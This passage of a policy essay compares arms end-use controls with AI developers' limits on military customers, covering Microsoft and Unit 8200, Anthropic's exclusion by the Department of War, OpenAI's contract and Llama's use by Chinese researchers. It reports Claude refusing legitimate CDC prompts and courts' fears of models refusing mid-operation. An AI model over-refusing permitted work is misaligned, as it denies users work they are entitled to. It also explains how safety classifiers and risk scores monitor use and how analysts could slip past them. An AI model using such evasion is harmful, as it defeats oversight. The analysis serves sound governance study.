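But the second review took less than six weeks and found supporting evidence without opening any files. Some of that evidence was probably already in Microsoft's records when it announced in May that it had found nothing. Microsoft said the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations", which suggests the first investigators did not know what to look for. They had mainly been asked about harm to people in Gaza, and a very large bill for storage in the Netherlands would not obviously have seemed relevant to that question.

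A cloud company could look for such patterns itself instead of waiting for press reports. It knows how much data each customer stores and which AI services the customer buys. If an intelligence agency stores thousands of terabytes and also pays for speech recognition and translation, the company would have reason to ask about the work. This check would raise false alarms, since a broadcaster digitising its archive might have a similar bill, but a company has few enough military intelligence customers to ask each one directly.

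The shut-off may also have come too late to affect the recordings. *The Guardian* reported on 25 September that Unit 8200 had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Its sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. If they were right, Microsoft disabled storage already largely empty, although Unit 8200 still lost the AI services. Microsoft could have frozen the account in August and investigated afterwards, but it would have punished a customer based on a newspaper report it had not yet checked.

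### Anthropic's two forbidden uses

Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed about the limits themselves, and nobody has shown that the Department broke them. Most of what the public knows about how the limits worked comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited two uses:

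- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, officials can lawfully buy some location records from data brokers, and a model could combine millions of them to work out who attended a protest.
- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** Anthropic did not think Claude could reliably choose and attack targets without a human, given the consequences of a mistake.

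The second objection might disappear as models improve. The first would not, because a more capable model would make the surveillance easier.

The Department had not treated these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. But during talks that autumn about putting Claude on a new military platform, it told Anthropic to remove all its limits and make Claude available to the Department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the remaining restrictions but kept these two.

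The dispute came to a head early the next year:

- **9 January 2026:** Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
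- **26 February:** Amodei refused in public.
- **27 February:** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal determinations. The Department's offices had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

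Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the other treated it as essential. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about new contract language on 4 March, the day the company received notice of its exclusion. He wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could see and control

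Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a way into deployed models. Her order sets out three layers of protection:

| Layer | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Versions tailored to national security users |
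| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Full list of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, but both forbidden uses remain |

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the Department's prompts or the risk scores, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department or its contractor had installed it. SpaceX, by contrast, can slow or cut a Starlink connection while a drone is using it.

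A deployed model also does not change on its own. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement. The Department and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

The monitoring system's risk scores could have flagged a request to track thousands of Americans, but the flag would have stayed inside a government system, so Anthropic would have depended on the Department to report its own breach. A contract could have required the Department to share a monthly count of high-risk prompts without revealing their content. The count would not have proved a breach, but a sudden rise would have given Anthropic a reason to ask questions.

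Anthropic got into trouble for asking questions, however. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael cited such an episode as a reason for the exclusion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as writing that it had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

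Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive who raised it was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. It was undisputed that Amodei had told the Department before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to that use. But a supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product can do little to find out except ask someone who can. If the customer treats the question as a threat, the supplier will probably stop asking.

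### The appeals court and the next version of Claude

Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that Hegseth had excluded it under two laws. Lin dealt with the narrower one, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She set aside the designation made under that law, along with the wider bans, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

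The challenge under the other law went straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. This law applies if anyone, not just an adversary, could "manipulate" how a product is built or run in a way that stops it from working. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law does not require a bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

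Katsas first described how Anthropic trains Claude, which he treated as a restriction in itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which sets out principles on matters such as privacy, political freedom and avoiding harm. It has also blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

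In one such case, in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution. But the refusals show that a model's training can block legitimate government work even when no one at the company acts to block it.

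Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

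The two courts therefore reached different results partly because they considered different models. Lin's findings concern the model already on the Department's computers, which Anthropic cannot access or change. The majority was also concerned with the next model, which Anthropic has not finished training. The Department depends on Anthropic for new models much as an F-35 operator depends on its supplier for updates.

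According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The obvious response is testing, since the Department can try out each new version and decline to install one that refuses military tasks. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why this would be insufficient. The best explanation is probably that tests cover only a sample of situations, so a model could pass them all and still refuse an unusual request in the middle of an operation.

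But this explanation applies to every developer. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and none can predict exactly when a model will do so. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers in that it had insisted on two written limits and told the Department about them in advance.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on roughly this ground. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she read the word as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress had not meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

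The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" (reprinted in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). It pointed out that the Department had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, which is good evidence that his advocacy alone did not cause the break. But on this reading, a developer that refuses to drop its usage limits can be excluded even if it keeps quiet about the refusal.

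### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that elected officials and the commanders under them, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful weapons. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

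The negotiations gave the Department some reason for concern. Michael said in a declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but an exception that only the supplier can grant gives the supplier some say in operations, and a commander facing incoming missiles would not want to wait for the company to answer.

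Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing what its product could safely do and was willing to lose the contract. A manufacturer that knows its engine fails in extreme cold should be able to say so and refuse to sell it for Arctic flights. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, the Department could have ended the contract and bought elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court.

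The comparison with an engine fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, which is a concern about how the product works. But its main objection was that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can reasonably reply that changing the law is Congress's job, though a company has no general duty to help with everything that is legal.

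The Department had a fair case for ending the contract and a weaker one for the wider penalties. It is normal to drop a supplier whose terms are unacceptable, and Lin agreed that the Department was free to choose its AI vendors. Barring military contractors from all business with that supplier, even on work unrelated to the military, is much harder to justify as a precaution against unreliable software. The appeals court did not uphold that ban, but it did uphold a narrower exclusion that covers contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Department. The majority accepted a "clean break" because checking every possible use of Claude by every major contractor would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

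The government also kept working with Anthropic in other areas. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it, and saw no explanation of why the government would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. She took this as evidence that the risk was not genuine. The deployments could also mean that some agencies needed the model badly enough to accept the risk.

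Neither ruling has settled the matter. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the panel's reading gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion that the panel upheld remains in force, and Anthropic says the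 designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It published parts of the contract the next day and added stronger wording on surveillance a few days later. The contract lets the Department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to accept. OpenAI said that it had still kept limits against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions.

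OpenAI planned to enforce these limits mainly through the way it supplied the models:

- **Cloud deployment.** The models would run only in the cloud, and the Department would not get copies to install on drones or other equipment in the field.
- **OpenAI's own safeguards.** OpenAI would decide which safety measures to run, including automated classifiers that check how people use the models, and could update them.
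- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would help with the deployment and keep an eye on it.

In principle, this gives OpenAI much more information than Anthropic had. A classifier could detect a request to build profiles of thousands of Americans, and a cleared employee could investigate. OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the Department broke the terms.

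The wording of the limits is weaker. The published clause on weapons forbids the models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The main Pentagon directive on such weapons does not ban them, but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If the Department decided that a weapon met that standard, OpenAI's clause might not prevent the models from directing it. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so the Department could not loosen the limits later by rewriting its directive. Even so, the protection is only as strict as the original directive.

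The revised clause on surveillance bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it covers personal data that the government buys from companies. OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. These terms improve on the first version, but critics objected that words such as "intentionally" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, and that the public had seen only extracts from the contract.

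In a leaked memo to his staff, quoted in Lin's order, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His view needs some caution because he was a competitor who had just lost the customer. But classifiers do have trouble identifying a user's purpose, since counting trucks in a satellite image and targeting them can start with the same request. Keeping the model off the drone does not fully solve this either, because a model in the cloud could choose a target and send the coordinates to the drone.

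The safeguards also fit awkwardly with the case against Anthropic. The Department excluded Anthropic partly because it feared the model would stop working during an operation, even though Anthropic could not alter its deployed model. It then signed with OpenAI, which would run its own safeguards on a live service. If a classifier blocked a lawful request in an emergency, OpenAI would have denied the military a function more directly than Anthropic ever could. The D.C. Circuit majority's definition of a supply chain risk does not depend on motive, so it would seem to cover such a block too.

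The most likely explanation is that the Department cared more about the contract than about the technology. OpenAI had accepted that lawful uses were permitted in principle, so officials could expect its safeguards not to block lawful missions. The Department can accept the safeguards as long as they rarely block anything it wants to do. A disagreement over a particular mission would test this, but it would probably be classified.

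### Chinese military researchers and Meta's Llama

Meta had even less control over Llama, a family of models whose weights it lets people download. Llama's licence terms prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. The researchers had published their paper that June. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body.

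The researchers took a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company described using Llama 2 to develop strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

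Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its terms, but it could do little else. It had no account to close and no record of what the researchers were doing with their copy of Llama. A lawsuit would have required a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institute. The breach became known because the researchers published their work, so a military laboratory that kept its work secret could have used Llama without anyone outside noticing.

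How much the Chinese army gained is unclear. A 13-billion-parameter model was small by 2024 standards, and 100,000 records is a modest amount of training data. Reuters could not confirm how well ChatBIT performed, and a research paper is not evidence that soldiers ever used it. Meta argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. The researchers could probably have built something similar from a Chinese open model.

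Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would allow American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, to use Llama for military work. Before that, Meta's ban on military use had probably restrained the American defence industry more than the Chinese army, since Meta could sue companies like Lockheed in an American court.

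## How the cases compare, and where arms controls do not fit AI

Buyers in most of the ten cases made fairly clear promises about who would hold an item, but suppliers could rarely see how buyers used it.

| Case | What the buyer promised | What the supplier could see | How breaches came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use certificates | No retransfer without consent | The document, and little after delivery | UN inquiries into UNITA's arms; Germany asked first | UN experts proposed penalties; Switzerland refused Germany |
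| US arms checks | Approved uses, no retransfer, secure storage | Serial numbers and storage sites | Embassy visits, buyers' own reports, the press, intelligence | Few clear findings or penalties |
| On-site inspections | No re-export, and often access for inspectors | Whatever the buyer showed them | Missing or hidden items, press photographs | An export halt for Lebanon, little for India or Jordan |
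| Weapons traces | Often no retransfer | Nothing until someone recovered the item | Investigators in war zones | Wider controls on parts |
| Arms in Sudan's war | In Bulgaria's account, to ask before re-exporting | Little after delivery | Journalists, Amnesty, UN experts | Few public steps against the UAE |
| Yemen and Gaza | Lawful use | Some intelligence, but seldom the buyer's targeting | UN panels, aid workers, journalists | Partial pauses, with exceptions |
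| Encryption and chip software | Little; the law barred certain customers | In Cadence's case, emails that identified the customer | Cadence's compliance review, after five years | Over $140 million in penalties |
| Spyware | Use only against terrorism and serious crime | The client's log, with the client's permission | Researchers, victims, WhatsApp | Some cutoffs, lawsuits, a US blacklist |
| Parts and remote services | Varied; Russian troops had promised SpaceX nothing | Starlink terminals' location and speed | Drones on the battlefield | A whitelist, but also cutoffs where there was no breach |
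| Cloud and AI for militaries | Microsoft: no unlawful harm. Anthropic: two forbidden uses | Microsoft: its business records. Anthropic: nothing on military systems | Microsoft: a newspaper. Anthropic: no known breach | Microsoft cut some services; the US military excluded Anthropic |

### Which breaches each method finds

Counting weapons reveals when some are missing, such as the 31 guns in Lebanon. Tracing a weapon shows which lawful holder lost it or passed it on. Neither method reveals much about a buyer that keeps its weapons secure but uses them against the wrong people. Suppliers mostly learned about this kind of misuse from outsiders, such as the charity whose hospital the Saudi-led coalition bombed, or the researchers who examined activists' phones for Pegasus.

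Outsiders could do this because misuse left evidence they could reach. An air strike leaves fragments and witnesses, and spyware can leave traces on the victim's phone. If an agency uses an AI model to sort the location records of a million people, it leaves nothing on their phones, and they may never find out. Outsiders exposed most misuse of weapons and spyware, but they would probably have trouble exposing AI surveillance.

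Insiders therefore matter more. *The Guardian* learned about the recordings on Microsoft's servers partly from sources in Unit 8200. Some of Microsoft's staff apparently knew a good deal too. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an article from the human rights institute IHRB, engineers in Israel, some of them former members of Unit 8200, worked with the unit to adapt the cloud platform. IHRB says the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people were the least forthcoming with investigators. Cadence had the same problem with its sales staff in China. The employees closest to a customer may have the most reason to keep quiet, which is a problem for a supplier that asks only them.

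### Seeing how the customer uses the product

GAO's audits of American monitoring made clear that counting missiles never showed how buyers used them. This weakens a common objection to applying the arms record to AI, that an inspector can count missiles but nobody can count what a model does. AI developers are no worse off than arms exporters in monitoring use, and a developer that hosts its own model may be much better off, because every request passes through computers it can monitor.

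The objection is stronger for missing items. Arms inspectors can at least tell that a missile has left its bunker, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

### A customer that can punish its supplier

Arms exporters usually sell to foreign governments, but Anthropic sold to its own, which could regulate and prosecute the company as well as cancel its contract. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out. According to the court order from the Northern District of California, agencies with no part in the dispute complied within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon did the same.

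Courts may also be slow to protect a supplier in wartime. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered Anthropic's case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. After the court upheld the exclusion in September, the technology trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had left contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

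Buyers have punished arms suppliers too. The Dutch parliament voted to stop buying Swiss weapons after Switzerland enforced its re-export rule, and American embassy staff worried that formal reports would upset the armies they monitored. These buyers could withhold only their own business and goodwill, whereas Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. A court set that ban aside.

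This difference is therefore real, but it depends on the customer. Israel's defence ministry had no comparable power over Microsoft. A developer could probably enforce a limit more easily against a small foreign army than against the government that regulates it, although that government might object to limits on the foreign army too. Israel, for example, reportedly encouraged NSO to resume work for Saudi Arabia after the company had stopped.

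### Contracts instead of law and diplomacy

A state can back its limits with criminal law and diplomatic pressure, while a company has its contract. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Duffy argues that OpenAI's only way to force the government to comply is its right to end its agreement. Anthropic had assumed that it was free to leave its agreement too.

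Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that technology suppliers' contracts often restrict where customers may use a product, or in which industries. States also use their legal powers less than the comparison implies. The US government went decades without formally finding a substantial violation of American arms law, and the Arms Trade Treaty leaves most decisions about diversion to each government.

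The most important legal power a company lacks is the power to compel evidence. The Commerce Department could subpoena Cadence, but a developer that suspects a military customer of misuse would have to request the records or sue, and the government could argue that they are secret. Paragon's contract reportedly let it end its work for Italy without proving misuse when Italy declined a check. A developer could write the same term into its own contracts if the customer agreed to it.

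Contract limits are also easy to reopen. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025 and demanded their removal within months. Arms buyers can't rewrite the exporter's law, though they can lobby for a change, and Swiss voters eventually relaxed their country's law.

### Copies and hosted models

A rifle can be in only one place at a time, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes. An inspector who finds the original weights on the approved computer still does not know whether copies exist elsewhere. Easy copying also defeated controls on encryption software.

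Most of this problem disappears if the developer never hands over the weights. A hosted model is more like Starlink than a rifle, because the developer can stop the service.

A classified deployment is harder to categorize. The customer holds the product, but the Department of War has shown no wish to pass copies to anyone else, so the developer's main worry is how the department uses the model. The developer can withhold the next version, but an installed model would keep doing the same work for as long as the computers lasted, whereas Iran's F-14s needed parts to keep flying. Withholding updates would hurt a customer that wants the best available model, but might not hurt one that only wants to sort location records.

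### A product with no single purpose

A customer can use the same AI model to translate a letter, write software and choose targets, and switch between these tasks in seconds. A clause such as "for border defence only" is therefore harder to write for a model than for an armoured vehicle.

But dual-use goods such as machine tools have always raised this difficulty, and vague terms once left American officials unable to act even over a military aircraft. The remedy in both cases is to define the forbidden use precisely, which is harder for AI because so many of its uses are borderline.

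Anthropic's two limits left a lot uncovered. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a commentary published by Oxford University, Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners, and that militaries already use AI to help generate targets in systems that do not count as autonomous weapons. If a model proposes a hundred targets and an officer approves each after a brief look, a ban on autonomous killing might not apply, because a human has made every decision.

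### A product that can refuse

A rifle fires no matter whom it is aimed at, but a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. That training stays with the model wherever it runs, including on networks the developer cannot see. This is the best argument that AI suppliers can do something arms exporters cannot.

Other software suppliers have built in limits. NSO says that Pegasus checks each phone number against a forbidden list, and SpaceX can set a speed above which a terminal stops working. Those limits depend on a phone number or a speed, but an AI model has to judge what the user is trying to do. It may wrongly refuse a public health agency's legitimate question, or help with a surveillance project because each request looks like ordinary data analysis.

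Trained refusals can also count against a supplier, as they did when the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion. Bloomberg reported that Judge Katsas said at the hearing, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." A developer that builds a limit into a military model may therefore supply evidence that the model is unreliable.

Testing could reduce this worry if both sides agreed beforehand on what the model should refuse. The developer would publish a set of forbidden requests and a larger set of permitted ones that look similar, and the military would run both before accepting a new version. The results could show whether a narrow refusal interferes with ordinary work. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. These tests could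 be part of that assessment.

### How quickly a rival can take over

One argument is that a developer that refuses a use achieves little, because the customer buys from somebody else. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, whereas an air force that gives up the F-35 may need a decade to replace it.

However, replacing a product takes longer than signing a contract. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and Rosen cites reports that the Pentagon was relying heavily on the model in its war with Iran when the formal notice arrived. Duffy quotes a senior defence official who told Axios that disentangling Anthropic's tools would be "an enormous pain". Militaries also build their own software around a model, and redoing that work takes time. A newcomer might still replace an AI supplier in months, which is much faster than replacing a supplier of fighter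 aircraft.

Substitutes also weakened suppliers' control in earlier cases. Germany restarted its own ammunition production, and a client that NSO drops can look for another spyware vendor. Arms exporters have tried to limit this problem by agreeing on common rules, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. AI developers have no such arrangement for military use, and competition law might make a private agreement between them risky. Customers can also turn to Chinese open models. By early 2026, more than 40 per cent of new models built from existing ones on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, were based on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Duffy.

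A refusal may still influence the next contract. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but asked for limits on the same two subjects, and it may have won those limits more easily because the Pentagon had just fought over them in public.

### Whether elected governments should set the limits

Thayer argues that a company cannot expect the benefits of becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", and that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war. The Starlink cases support him. When Elon Musk declined to extend coverage to Crimea, one businessman decided whether a country at war could carry out an attack. People who like Anthropic's limits might object if another company refused to let its model help defend Taiwan, and voters could not remove that company's chief executive.

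Amodei accepted much of this. In his public refusal he wrote that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He claimed only the right to decide in advance what his company would sell. The dispute is harder to settle once the military uses the product and depends on it, which is the situation Thayer has in mind.

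His argument also supports legislation better than it supports contracts that allow "all lawful uses". Duffy agrees that a company's terms of service should not determine how governments use AI in war, but concludes that Congress should. Much of the current restraint is executive policy. Rosen points out that the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons is an internal policy, not a statute, and in June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it. If a contract allows whatever is lawful and Congress has passed no law on the subject, the customer largely sets its own limits.

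Several legislators have proposed limits of their own:

- **Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill.** Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) summarises a ban on three Pentagon uses of AI: launching nuclear weapons, mass domestic surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement.
- **The Senate committee's defence bill.** Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a text that would require autonomous weapons systems to keep records of how they selected targets and to let an operator intervene. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.
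- **The House committee's version.** It tells the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion.

According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, the Pentagon replied to Anthropic that the department's own guidelines already prohibited mass surveillance with AI. If so, a statutory ban should add few new restrictions on the Pentagon. As of 22 October, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put such limits in the annual defence bill.

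A statute would remove two of the developer's problems, because it would bind customers equally, whichever vendor they used, and the government could not easily punish a company for insisting on it. Violations would still be hard to detect. American arms law already limits what buyers may do, but officials still closed cases without finding out what had happened.

### Vetting and named end users

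Some arms-trade tools would need little change to work for AI. Before a sale, a developer could ask who will use the model and for what, as a licensing officer does. These questions matter most when the model reaches users through other companies. Claude reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and Rosen describes Palantir as the main route by which Anthropic's models reach the British defence ministry. A retransfer clause could require each reseller to name its government users and get consent before adding another.

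Vetting suits foreign customers better than domestic ones. An American developer can turn away a foreign intelligence agency that jails journalists, but it is unlikely to assess the Pentagon's human rights record and refuse to sell to it. It could still vet individual programmes, because a logistics office and a domestic intelligence unit in the same department pose very different risks.

### Logs that the customer cannot quietly edit

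A military customer will object that a complete record of its requests would reveal its operations. A tamper-evident log can partly answer this objection, because an outside body can help protect the log without reading it. One common method uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. Changing even one letter of the data produces a different code.

1. Each time someone uses the model, the system records the request and calculates a hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.
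2. Every day the system sends the latest hash to an outside body, such as an auditor or a court.
3. If there is an investigation later, a cleared inspector recalculates the hashes from the log. If somebody has deleted or changed a request from March, the result will not match the codes that the outside body holds.

The outside body learns nothing about the operation from the codes. But the method cannot reveal requests that were never logged. As with Pegasus, the log is useful only if someone has the right to open it.

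### Inspections and reporting duties

A contract could give cleared inspectors the right to read a sample of requests. The inspectors should choose some of these at random, which Blue Lantern officials do not do when they select cases to check. If 1 per cent of an office's requests broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would include at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time. If only one request in 10,000 did, a sample of that size would include no violations about 97 per cent of the time. Random samples can show whether an office generally keeps to its limits, but inspectors also need tips and warning signs to find a rare, serious abuse.

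The inspectors need not work for the developer. An inspector general (an independent auditor within the government) might be more acceptable to the military than the developer's inspectors, though less independent of it. Duffy calls for stronger outside oversight and for Congress to investigate how the Pentagon uses AI.

Customers could also have a duty to report their own breaches. Foreign partners already report some possible violations of American arms agreements, though seldom their own misuse. The Senate committee's bill would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That would help engineers, but an AI system that carries out an illegal surveillance order perfectly has not failed. A reporting duty would therefore have to explicitly cover forbidden uses. It would also need a deadline, to avoid the delays GAO found at the State Department.

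Insiders are likely to see misuse first, so protecting them may be worth more than another inspection. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, describes a Senate bill that would create confidential and anonymous channels for staff who report misuse of AI. IHRB reports that Microsoft, after its own experience, promised employees better ways to raise concerns and said it would periodically review how customers use its products.

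### Suspension in steps

A supplier whose only remedy is to end the contract may put up with a lot before using it. Microsoft disabled only some of Israel's services, and an AI developer could similarly go through several steps:

1. Ask the customer for an explanation by a fixed date.
2. Suspend the office or the function involved, and leave other users alone.
3. Withhold the next version of the model.
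4. End the contract, with enough notice for the customer to move to another supplier.

Requiring notice before suspending service would address the military's fear that a model might stop working during an operation. It would also give a dishonest customer time to finish what it was doing, as Unit 8200 had time to move its data. A contract could allow immediate suspension for domestic surveillance and require notice for uses connected to combat, because stopping a surveillance project for a week is unlikely to get soldiers killed.

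After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer would take a risk by reserving even these powers, however good its motives. A right to suspend service would be safer if Congress or the contract expressly authorised it, and the military would have to want the model enough to agree.

### A ban on mass domestic surveillance in three deployments

Suppose a US military intelligence agency lawfully buys phone-location records for 200,000 people in an American city. It wants to use an AI model to work out who attended a protest and whom they met afterwards. The agency's agreement with the model's developer forbids mass surveillance of Americans.

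Suppose an agency's analysts send a hosted model 20,000 surveillance requests, each covering ten people. The developer's automated surveillance classifier flags half of these requests, along with one in every thousand harmless ones. If the agency also sends about a million harmless requests a day, the classifier raises 1,000 false alarms daily. If the analysts finish in ten days, they add another 1,000 flags a day, and the sudden doubling should attract attention. If they spread the work over 200 days, they add only 50 a day, which reviewers could easily overlook.

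The analysts could also ask the model to write a program that matches phones to places, then run it on the agency's own computers. The developer would see an ordinary coding request but not the location records.

If reviewers do notice, they can block the requests, ask the agency for an explanation and suspend its account. This assumes that the contract lets them read the requests and the developer, rather than its cloud partner, holds the records. The agency could then complain that a supplier had interfered with lawful intelligence work, which is how the Pentagon described its dispute with Anthropic.

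In a classified deployment, the developer sees none of the requests. The model might refuse some of them, and a monitoring system might give them high risk scores, but the refusals and scores stay on the agency's network. An analyst, a supervisor or an inspector general could detect a breach of the limits on use, but the developer would probably hear about it from a leak, if at all. The developer could then withhold the next version or go to court, where it would have trouble proving what happened.

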